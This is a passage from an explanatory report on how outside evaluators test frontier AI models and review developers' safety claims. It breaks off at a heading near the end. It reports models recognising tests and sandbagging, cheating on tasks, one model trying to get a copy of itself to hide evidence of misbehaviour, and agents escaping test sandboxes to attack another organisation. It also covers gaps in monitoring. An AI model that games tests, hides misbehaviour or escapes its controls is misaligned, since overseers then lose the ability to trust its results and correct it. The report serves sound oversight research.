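The bound is only an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. The rule also depends on assumptions that real tests often violate. The trials have to be independent, and 300 runs of the same scenario are weak evidence about other scenarios. The failure rate has to stay constant, but an attacker who finds one weakness will use it repeatedly. Most importantly, the trials have to resemble real use. If the model behaves differently in a test, no number of trials will show how often it fails in real use.

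### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how a model can exploit this by deliberately underperforming on a test of ability, or by acting more safely and cooperatively than it otherwise would. Developers need not have intended any of this. OpenAI found that o3 and its later models reasoned more about features of their situation, such as whether they are being tested, during training meant to improve their abilities. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within months.

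The simplest way to measure whether a model suspects it is being tested is to read its chain of thought. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 questions in a setting where high scores might lead its developers to remove its knowledge or block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered almost everything correctly, so there was little sign of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. But Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples. The high scores are therefore weaker evidence against sandbagging than they appear.

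A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has, so Anthropic has an investigator examine each transcript with tools for reading the model's internal activity. A judge scores the awareness from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the awareness appears connected to a concrete choice the model made. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses these figures and objects that Anthropic barely estimates how the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

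If a model recognised 43% of 300 clean trials as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 171 would be informative, and the upper bound would rise from 1% to about 1.8%. Even this figure is optimistic, because the trials a model recognises may well be those with the most blatant temptations, which would leave only the least demanding ones.

An evaluator can measure how awareness of a test affects a model's behaviour by changing what the model is told. In a quick and tentative experiment, peralice used a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. A clean result would therefore be weaker evidence of how the newer model behaves when it does not expect a test.

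Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found this in all six models they studied, comparing behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right objective and naming a wrong one shifted its success rate in opposite directions. This may fit with the Fable result, since the added line mentioned behaviour and so revealed part of the objective. If so, a model's guess about what the tester wants matters more than its knowledge that it is being tested. Evaluators can't correct for this by lowering every score by a set amount, because a wrong guess can make a model look worse than it is.

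This also makes it harder to judge whether a later model has improved. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. A later model with far fewer visible faults might only be better at hiding them. Comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, is one way to start telling improvement from concealment, but the records of real use belong to the developer.

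## How much access do outside evaluators need?

How much access an evaluator needs depends on what it is trying to find out. It can learn what customers can get from a product by testing it as a customer would, but it needs much more access to learn what the model could do if someone stole it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about the model, and time. Computing power belongs with time because a cap on queries limits a test just as a deadline does.

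### What each kind of access is for

| Access to | Question it helps to answer | What stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model | What can customers make it do? | Whether the results apply to the product |
| Earlier checkpoints | When did an ability or fault appear? | Whether later training removed a fault or hid it |
| A version without refusal training | Could the model do this if it were willing? | Whether refusals conceal an ability |
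| Safety filters, on and off | Which layer stopped the attack? | How the model behaves once a filter fails |
| Chain of thought | Did the model fail, refuse or hold back? | Why a score is low |
| Fine-tuning | Can a little extra training bring out more? | Whether an ability is missing or only suppressed |
| Weights and activations | What information does the model hold internally? | Whether good answers have a sound cause |
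| Training data and methods | What could the model have learned? | Where to look for faults, and where they came from |
| The developer's own results | Do inside and outside tests agree? | Whether the developer chose its best runs |
| Time and computing power | Has the score stopped rising? | Whether the limit lies in the model or in the test |

Researchers usually group access to the model by depth. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information or control, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next token. White-box access gives access to the internals: the weights, the activations (the numbers the model computes while processing an input) and the gradients, which show how a small change would affect the output.

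Even a little internal information can replace a lot of testing. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who samples 300 answers has a 74% chance of never seeing it, since 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74. An evaluator who can see token probabilities can calculate the 1 in 1,000 figure directly by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in that answer. But this works only for a wording the evaluator has thought of, and the model could give the same answer in many other words.

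Information about training helps the evaluator interpret a result. If the developer kept virology papers out of the training data, a low virology score probably reflects a real lack of knowledge. If the developer trained the model on those papers and later tried to remove that knowledge, the model may still have it despite a low score. Developers sometimes share very little. In one case that Charnock and colleagues cite, OpenAI gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which is reassuring only if those results were sound.

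Evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or re-run failed ones. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Deeper access can partly make up for a short test, because evaluators who can see token probabilities need fewer samples to get a precise answer, but extra documents don't help if evaluators have no time to read them.

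### The argument over black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that an AI system has far too many possible inputs to search. A black-box auditor can prove that a fault exists by triggering it, but can say little about faults that no test triggered.

Their main example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. An auditor with black-box access can tell the model that the user is conservative, then that the user is liberal, and compare the answers. Matching answers show only that the model didn't pander on those prompts. With white-box access, the auditor can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If no classifier can do it, the model probably has no information about the user's politics that it could use to pander, which is stronger evidence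 than a set of matching answers. A successful classifier would prove less, because a model may represent a user's politics without using that information in its answers.

Internal access also helps evaluators construct better attacks. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the gradients of an open model to construct hostile inputs, then trying the same inputs on the closed models. Such inputs often look like gibberish, so a person writing prompts by hand would be very unlikely to find them.

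Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, code, training data and the developer's own findings. Researchers who could inspect widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier checks had missed. An auditor testing only the finished model could have seen harmful outputs without learning where they came from.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests carry less risk, work on any kind of model, and measure how the system behaves in practice. This is consistent with Casper and colleagues, since a minimum can still be insufficient. Evaluators have good reason to keep testing behaviour even when they can inspect the internals, because a concept inside a model may have no effect on what the model does.

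*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) later showed that deeper access does not guarantee correct findings either. One team prepared five models and secretly trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. A second team had 160 working hours to identify the two, using prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' activations. It identified one, missed the other and wrongly flagged the remaining three models. The activation measurements gave some correct signals but also false alarms, and the team could not tell them apart. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, up from one.

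Training restored ability much better than it exposed deception. Training on a single correct example from the test returned both underperforming models to full performance, but it also improved some of the honest models, which made it a poor detector. That matters less to an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do, because the restored score is the relevant one whether or not the model was hiding anything. The result may not carry over to a model that develops this behaviour on its own, because the researchers built it into these models.

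### The Access Levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the parts of access into three levels, which they intend to match the standards for "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Each level includes everything in the previous one.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, checkpoints, a version without refusal training, chain of thought, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, sampling controls, filter responses | Activations, gradients, custom training objectives, the filters themselves |
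| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, details of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Detailed test methods, settings for tools and sampling | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A large jump in ability | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

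Current practice falls at different levels for different kinds of access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the raw chain of thought and a version without the usual guard rails, which is roughly AL1 for model access. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes classifier scores and details of how the safeguards work, which belong to AL2. METR had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5, half the minimum for AL1.

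As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, and of no frontier developer that had disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires. They relied on public information, so they may have missed private arrangements that gave evaluators more access. Their scale also doesn't describe well the employee-like access that some evaluators have since had inside companies. The researchers think developers can clearly provide AL2 today, because existing technical and legal safeguards can contain most of the added risk.

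### A biology test at each level

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, supply figures that show what a change of level can do to a result. They took a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and applied eight methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget something. The subject was biology that could help someone cause harm. They measured what was left with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of such knowledge. These are the scores for one of the better methods, called ELM:

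| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 70% |
| After unlearning, ordinary questions | 24% |
| After unlearning, best adversarial prompts | 38% |
| After unlearning, best alteration of the model itself | 71% |

Suppose a company owned this model and an outsider had to judge whether it was dangerous. At AL1, the outsider asks the questions and the model scores 24%, about what it would get by guessing among four options. A version without refusal training would not help, because the model isn't refusing. Adversarial prompts raise the score to 38%, which is suspicious but still looks more like ignorance than knowledge. A black-box evaluator might not reach even 38%, because some of the prompting methods that Che and colleagues used required gradients. The outsider would probably report a false negative, concluding that the model lacks the knowledge.

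At AL2, the outsider can fine-tune the model, which removes the false negative. With at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, fine-tuning recovered more than 30 percentage points for every unlearning method that had left the model usable. That little training could hardly have taught the model the subject, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

AL3 would do more to explain the score than to raise it. The outside evaluator could look for traces of the knowledge in the model's activations and check what the model was trained on.

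Customers can't fine-tune the model if its weights stay secret and the developer sells no fine-tuning service, so the 71% may overstate the danger they pose. But prompting attacks improve, and evaluators can't test prompts that don't exist yet. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best known prompting attack in 64 of 65 versions of the model, and at least as much as private attacks from UK AISI in 60. The fine-tuned score is therefore a cautious estimate of what a future attacker might extract. It is often too high, so an evaluator should report it beside the score from prompts. All these figures come from versions of one small model, and a multiple-choice test does not measure whether anyone could use the answers to make a weapon.

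### What developers stand to lose

The weights are the most valuable thing a developer could lose. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Anyone who copies the weights gets the trained model without paying for it and can remove its safeguards, so governments also treat weight security as a matter of national security.

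In February 2023 Meta distributed its model LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, uses this well-known case to illustrate accidental exposure. Few of the study's other examples of theft and misuse involve evaluators, so the public evidence of danger from handing out copies is much stronger than the evidence of danger from evaluators themselves.

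Smaller disclosures can also do harm. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture. Records of successful attacks on a safeguard would help real attackers. An evaluator that works for several companies might carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues respond that employees may pose a greater risk of this, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

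Giving evaluators access also takes staff time, because someone at the company has to set up the accounts, supervise the work and answer questions, often just before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest a single liaison and standard terms. With these, the two sides would not have to negotiate again for each model.

A good access arrangement has to protect the evaluator's confidential information as well as the developer's. A developer that sees the test questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test would then no longer give reliable results.

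### Sharing a model without handing it over

The simplest remedy is for the evaluator to work in a secure room on the developer's premises, using the developer's machines with full access to the model, and to leave without a copy. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, inspects nuclear sites in a similar way. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluation to any remote method, but they doubt it can become widespread soon, because AI has no equivalent of the Agency and states may suspect foreign inspectors of spying. Voluntary visits are possible in the meantime.

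In a second method, the developer gives the evaluator a mock model or mock data with the same structure as the real version. The evaluator writes and debugs the test on the mock version and submits the code. The developer then runs the code on the real version and returns the result. PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined, supports this kind of work. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes how PySyft lets a researcher propose questions remotely.

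In one trial, EleutherAI and OpenMined had an outsider examine private training data for dangerous knowledge about particular biological agents. The outsider had no direct access to the data and learned its structure from an imitation dataset. This method would complement the biology test above because it could show whether a model was trained on the relevant papers. However, a developer who checks the outsider's code before running it also sees the test. A "clean team" could reduce this problem. Brundage and colleagues use the term for staff who may see confidential information but take no part in competitive decisions.

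A secure enclave can keep both sides' secrets at once. It is a sealed part of a computer's hardware that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner cannot look inside. A test in an enclave runs roughly as follows:

1. The two sides agree on the program that will run the test and on what results may leave the enclave.
2. The hardware issues a signed fingerprint of the program it has loaded. Each side checks that this is the agreed program.
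3. The developer sends in the encrypted model and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The program runs the test and releases the agreed results, with a signature showing which program and model produced them.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing the signed result in a public register, so that users could verify that they are using the version of the model that passed.

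In one of the first trials, in 2024, OpenMined worked with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic to run a test in an enclave on an NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, GPT-2, an open model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's own model. The biology questions were also public, so neither side had a real secret at stake. The trial helped to identify missing features.

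Tlaie and Farrell wrote in 2025 that nobody knew whether secure enclaves could handle models with billions of weights. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that two organisations have since run a double-blind evaluation. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot with its Gemini model in which the evaluator could not see the weights and Google could not see the test prompts. The pilot suggests that enclaves can now handle models of that size, at least for tests that send prompts and read answers.

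Such a test protects secrets, but an evaluator that sends prompts into an enclave still has only black-box access. The same hardware could in principle run a program that inspects activations. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch, since Google cannot point out an error in the answer key if it cannot see the questions.

Purely mathematical methods are further from use. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it, but Tlaie and Farrell judged it far from ready for modern language models. A zero-knowledge proof could prove that a model passed a test without revealing the model, but in 2025 nobody had shown that this would work for the largest models.

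### What RUSI recommends

Hurel and colleagues held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts for their RUSI study, which Google supported. They rated how much each kind of access adds to each kind of threat. They considered the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest, because someone could use it to remove safeguards or plant a hidden fault. Sending queries was among the least risky, but it still allows a determined user to train a rival model on the answers. Stolen passwords, and accounts that stay open after the evaluation ends, made every other risk worse. The ratings are expert judgements, and the researchers call them indicative.

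Most of the controls RUSI recommends are ordinary computer security measures. Evaluators should get only the access their task requires, through accounts that expire automatically and hardware keys that are hard to steal. Developers should keep weights in enclaves or other environments that block copying. Contracts should require both sides to report breaches, and should protect researchers who act in good faith. For the field as a whole, RUSI wants common standards for granting and withdrawing access, pooled information about incidents, and a shared vocabulary, for which it offers the Access Levels as one option.

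These measures weaken the argument that deeper access is too dangerous to grant, but they do not show how much access an evaluator should get. Hurel and colleagues chose not to define sufficient access. Casper and colleagues suggest a process in which a developer could object to a particular request and have the dispute adjudicated, whereas under voluntary arrangements the developer's refusal is final.

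## What can evaluators working inside a company examine?

The Access Levels describe what an evaluator may do with a model and learn about it. They leave out much of the company around the model, such as the software that monitors its AI agents and the people who read the alerts. Evaluators have to examine these inside the company because the developer cannot send them out. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that this access should match that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. Charnock also led the work on the Access Levels.

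### What a finished model does not reveal

Companies use new models internally long before they release them. Their agents write code, run experiments, and help train and monitor other models. These agents may have fewer safeguards than public products, and may be able to access model weights or start training runs. According to Apollo Research, a misaligned model at this stage could, for example, start running unsupervised inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. A test of the final checkpoint comes too late to catch either. If the company never plans to release the model, outsiders may never test it.

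Several incidents in 2026 happened during internal testing, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Charnock and colleagues also cite three incidents at Anthropic and one at Meta. In each of these four, a model taking a hacking test reached the internet because someone had misconfigured the test environment, and then broke into another organisation's systems. Testing the models through an API could not have exposed these errors, because they were in the companies' own set-ups.

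Evaluators also learn little from a finished model about how it came to behave as it does. During o3's training, the rate of its written remarks about being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. A model may later stop writing such thoughts down or learn to phrase them innocently, which would make the final checkpoint look better than an earlier one. Anthropic has disclosed that, because of an error, the model's reward in 8% of training episodes depended partly on its private reasoning, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. An outsider reading the finished model's chain of thought cannot tell that this happened.

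Embedded evaluators can also partly get around evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, by reading records of the model's ordinary work. Apollo Research found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less than its predecessors. But the model mentioned being tested so often, once writing "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought", that Apollo trusted this result less.

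Nuclear plants and banks already host inspectors in this way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American banks, keeps examiners on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank must provide a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems. These precedents suggest that a company can host outsiders without losing control of its secrets. But these inspectors have legal authority, whereas AI evaluators rely on the company's goodwill for access to anything embarrassing.

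### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues focus on risks from a company's internal use of AI. They list seven questions that the developer and evaluator should settle before the evaluation starts.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions; model alignment | At least these three |
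| How do they gather information? | Systems; staff; documents | All three, with access equal to that of comparable employees |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; until they meet agreed criteria; continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come, if not continuously? | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | On a schedule, and after serious incidents or major changes |
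| What terms apply? | Access rights; security rules; independence; legal protection | Agree on all four in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing; the fact of the review; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular; a senior employee; the board or a similar body; a government body | A named senior employee, then the board, and in time a government body |

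Evaluators working inside a company can examine its monitoring, which can fail because a monitor does not cover an agent, misclassifies what the agent did, or raises an alert that nobody reads in time. Coverage can be high overall and still have a serious gap. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the hacking evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has since widened its monitoring requirements. Accuracy depends partly on what a monitor can see. METR found that monitors caught 80% of misbehaviour on average with access to the agent's reasoning and 52% without it. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated the stages at which software summarises alerts and people review them. In an early embedded exercise, METR (2026) found weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring,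 some of which Anthropic has since repaired.

Security controls are the backup if monitoring fails. Evaluators could instruct a capable model to try to escape from its sandbox, the closed environment where the company runs its agents, and see whether anyone notices. They could also check whether an agent can obtain passwords, data or computing power that its task does not require. Charnock and colleagues knew of no one who had tried such an assessment, and they expect developers to hesitate because details of a sandbox would help an attacker.

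To assess alignment, evaluators could test checkpoints throughout training and sample the training tasks to see whether a model can earn rewards by cheating. They could also ask the company's researchers whether they expect current alignment methods to work on the models it will have in three, six and twelve months. Evaluators also need to check the company's own alignment tests. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in a model called "Hacker-Opus", which was strongly inclined to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

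The paper recommends combining information from systems, staff and documents because each source can correct the others. Suppose a written policy requires every agent to run in a sandbox. The engineers may know of exceptions, and a live test may turn up others they don't know about. Each source also has drawbacks. Live tests can set off false alarms or disrupt real work. Staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators can't see. Documents create legal risk because a court can order their disclosure, as when an American court made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. When evaluators ask for something more, the paper says the developer should provide it or give a specific reason for refusing.

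**How long to stay.** METR's exercise at Anthropic took one person three weeks. A fixed period is easy to plan, but both sides must choose it before the evaluators understand the systems, and the findings go out of date as the company changes its agents and monitors. Evaluators who stay can watch those changes and check that fixes work. They may also grow too close to the company, so the paper suggests having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. A harder problem is that few organisations are qualified to do this work, and continuously assessing several companies would take many of their staff away from testing models before release. Where continuous assessment isn't yet feasible, the paper's second choice is periodic visits that last until the evaluators have answered their questions.

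If a developer chooses when evaluators visit, it may pick a time when it expects good results. A regular schedule prevents this but gives the company time to prepare. Unannounced visits, which food inspectors use, would show how the company normally works, but they are hard to arrange when visitors need vetting, company laptops and supervision. Visits can also follow certain events, such as a failed safeguard or a large jump in a model's abilities, so that evaluators come when they are most needed. The developer still has to report these events, because often nobody else can see them.

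The contract between the developer and the evaluators should specify what evaluators can see and how they can ask for more. It should also protect them from lawsuits over good-faith testing and preserve their right to blow the whistle. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job with the developer or a competitor, to protect the developer's secrets and the evaluators' independence. They also rule out significant commercial ties and payment that depends on the result.

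Publishing only the fact that a review took place may reassure the public without telling it anything about safety. A summary gives the conclusions, but readers need a detailed report to judge the evidence. Detailed reports take longer to prepare. They are also more likely to expose secrets, so the paper proposes giving developers a narrow right to redact. It also proposes that developers publish which recommendations they will adopt.

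Publishing a finding is a poor way to deal with an urgent danger, because it takes time and the report may have to leave out the details. The paper therefore proposes making one senior employee formally accountable for the company's response. That employee may have reasons to play down a finding that would be expensive to fix, so the evaluators should also be able to go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This only helps if the body is independent of the managers and can force them to act. METR's public account of its exercise at Anthropic describes no such route for evaluators to use if Anthropic refused to make repairs.

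### Two promises and five arrangements

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to hosting embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team ongoing access, desks, company laptops, and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessment teams. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

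Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had started receiving employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

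| Evaluator and host | Scope | Staff and length | What they can use | Who can refuse a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's models, safety practices and risk management | Six people, ongoing | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams use them | Anthropic, though it cannot veto publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine alignment or control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and staff | OpenAI, including requests to speak to staff it has not pre-approved |
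| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Staff approved by OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI; Transluce can appeal to executives and a board committee |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR researchers, for a first phase | That run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | OpenAI, but METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
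| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Researchers who specialise in model internals | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's software | OpenAI, as host |

Anthropic's arrangement closely follows Amodei's promise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic compares the team's role to that of resident bank examiners. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. But Anthropic can require redactions in some categories of information, and it decides what belongs in them. It plans to propose by 15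 December how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

OpenAI's arrangements are much narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the pilot's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a pledge by AI companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators. It did not mention Altman's promise, and Mowshowitz thinks the company is retreating from it.

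In one respect, Transluce's terms come close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or raise a concern with the committee directly. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so for those models the committee may be the only reader with authority over OpenAI's managers.

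### Do OpenAI's pilots go far enough?

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers thought the pilots fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticised the assessors' "very narrow scopes". Only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could easily deter employees with concerns about OpenAI, who are among the people an evaluator most needs to hear from.

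Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots as valuable work that OpenAI did voluntarily with credible partners, but agreed that they did not keep the promise. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements. That may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders little basis for judging OpenAI.

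Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said they were getting deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reported in September that OpenAI planned to divide the work among assessors according to their expertise. One argument for this is that a small team can investigate one question more thoroughly than it can investigate a whole company. OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

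Dividing the work can also leave gaps between the parts. OpenAI's September plan included testing how agents interact with access controls and sandboxes. None of the four pilots is mainly about this, although the Hugging Face attack began with an escape from a sandbox. OpenAI also wrote that access should help assessors "identify risks we may have missed". That is harder when the company chooses the questions, because it is unlikely to ask about a risk it has missed.

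The evaluators do not claim to have full access. In September, Apollo Research wrote that meaningful outside testing requires access equal to an employee's. It then accepted less access and titled its announcement *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo considers its right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to the deal. Transluce will report which extra access it requested, whether OpenAI agreed, and how this affected its conclusions.

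The pilots give outsiders much more access than they had before, though the critics are right about the promise. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for sabotage and deception, and could read the chain of thought on two of them. Apollo now has six people inside the company for four months, with access to checkpoints and training data. METR's pilot may do the most to make up for a narrow scope, because METR can follow up whatever it finds within the training run.

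### First results

METR published two results of its work at Anthropic on 5 November, three weeks after the company announced the arrangement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had addressed the same question when it tested Claude Opus 5.5, but this time it had extensive internal data. According to NPR, the finding that AI was significantly speeding up model development raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even people who had seen that evidence were unsure what it showed, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

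The other publication, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on a private version of the report and other non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR published this second judgement even though it was less comfortable for Anthropic, which is some evidence that working inside the company had not made METR unwilling to disagree.

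The pilots at OpenAI are too recent for a similar check. Transluce's staff were due to start in early December, and Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. Apollo plans two reports. One will cover whether training rewards models for undermining their safeguards. The other will cover how models behave in tests and internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect such behaviour.

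## How do outsiders check a developer's own safety claims?

METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5 produced new evidence about what the model could do. Someone reviewing a developer's risk report instead starts from the developer's evidence and checks whether it supports the conclusion.

Testing a model and reviewing its developer's risk report catch different mistakes. METR could have run hundreds more tasks on Mythos 5 without learning whether Anthropic would notice if the model misbehaved inside the company. A review can address that question because a risk report has to combine the model's abilities, its tendencies and the safeguards around it in one argument. But a reviewer who reads only the report will probably accept a test score that the developer recorded wrongly.

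### Taking an argument apart

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, when Anthropic issued a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The clearest example is its May 2026 review of the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February report (METR, 2026).

| Part of the argument | What METR found |
|---|---|
| The claim | The risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field is very low |
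| The evidence | An internal survey about use of the model, with too few answers, coarse answer options and poor framing |
| An unstated assumption | The danger begins only when AI automates research fully, although AI could speed research up a great deal before then |
| A reporting error | Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no" |
| Missing evidence | Other measures that would give earlier warning of progress |
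| The verdict | The conclusion is right, but the report does not establish it |

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because other evidence had appeared since Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields.

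A weak argument for a correct conclusion is still a problem, because the developer may use the same argument for its next model. The outside evidence that made up for the weak argument in February came from a model the public could use. If a company uses a model only internally, there will be no public reports about it, and the company's argument has to be good enough without them.

The review led to some changes, and METR published an updated version that took account of revisions it expected Anthropic to make. The updated version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still finds that the report does not adequately support its own conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the same model, however, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

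### Two reviews of the August report

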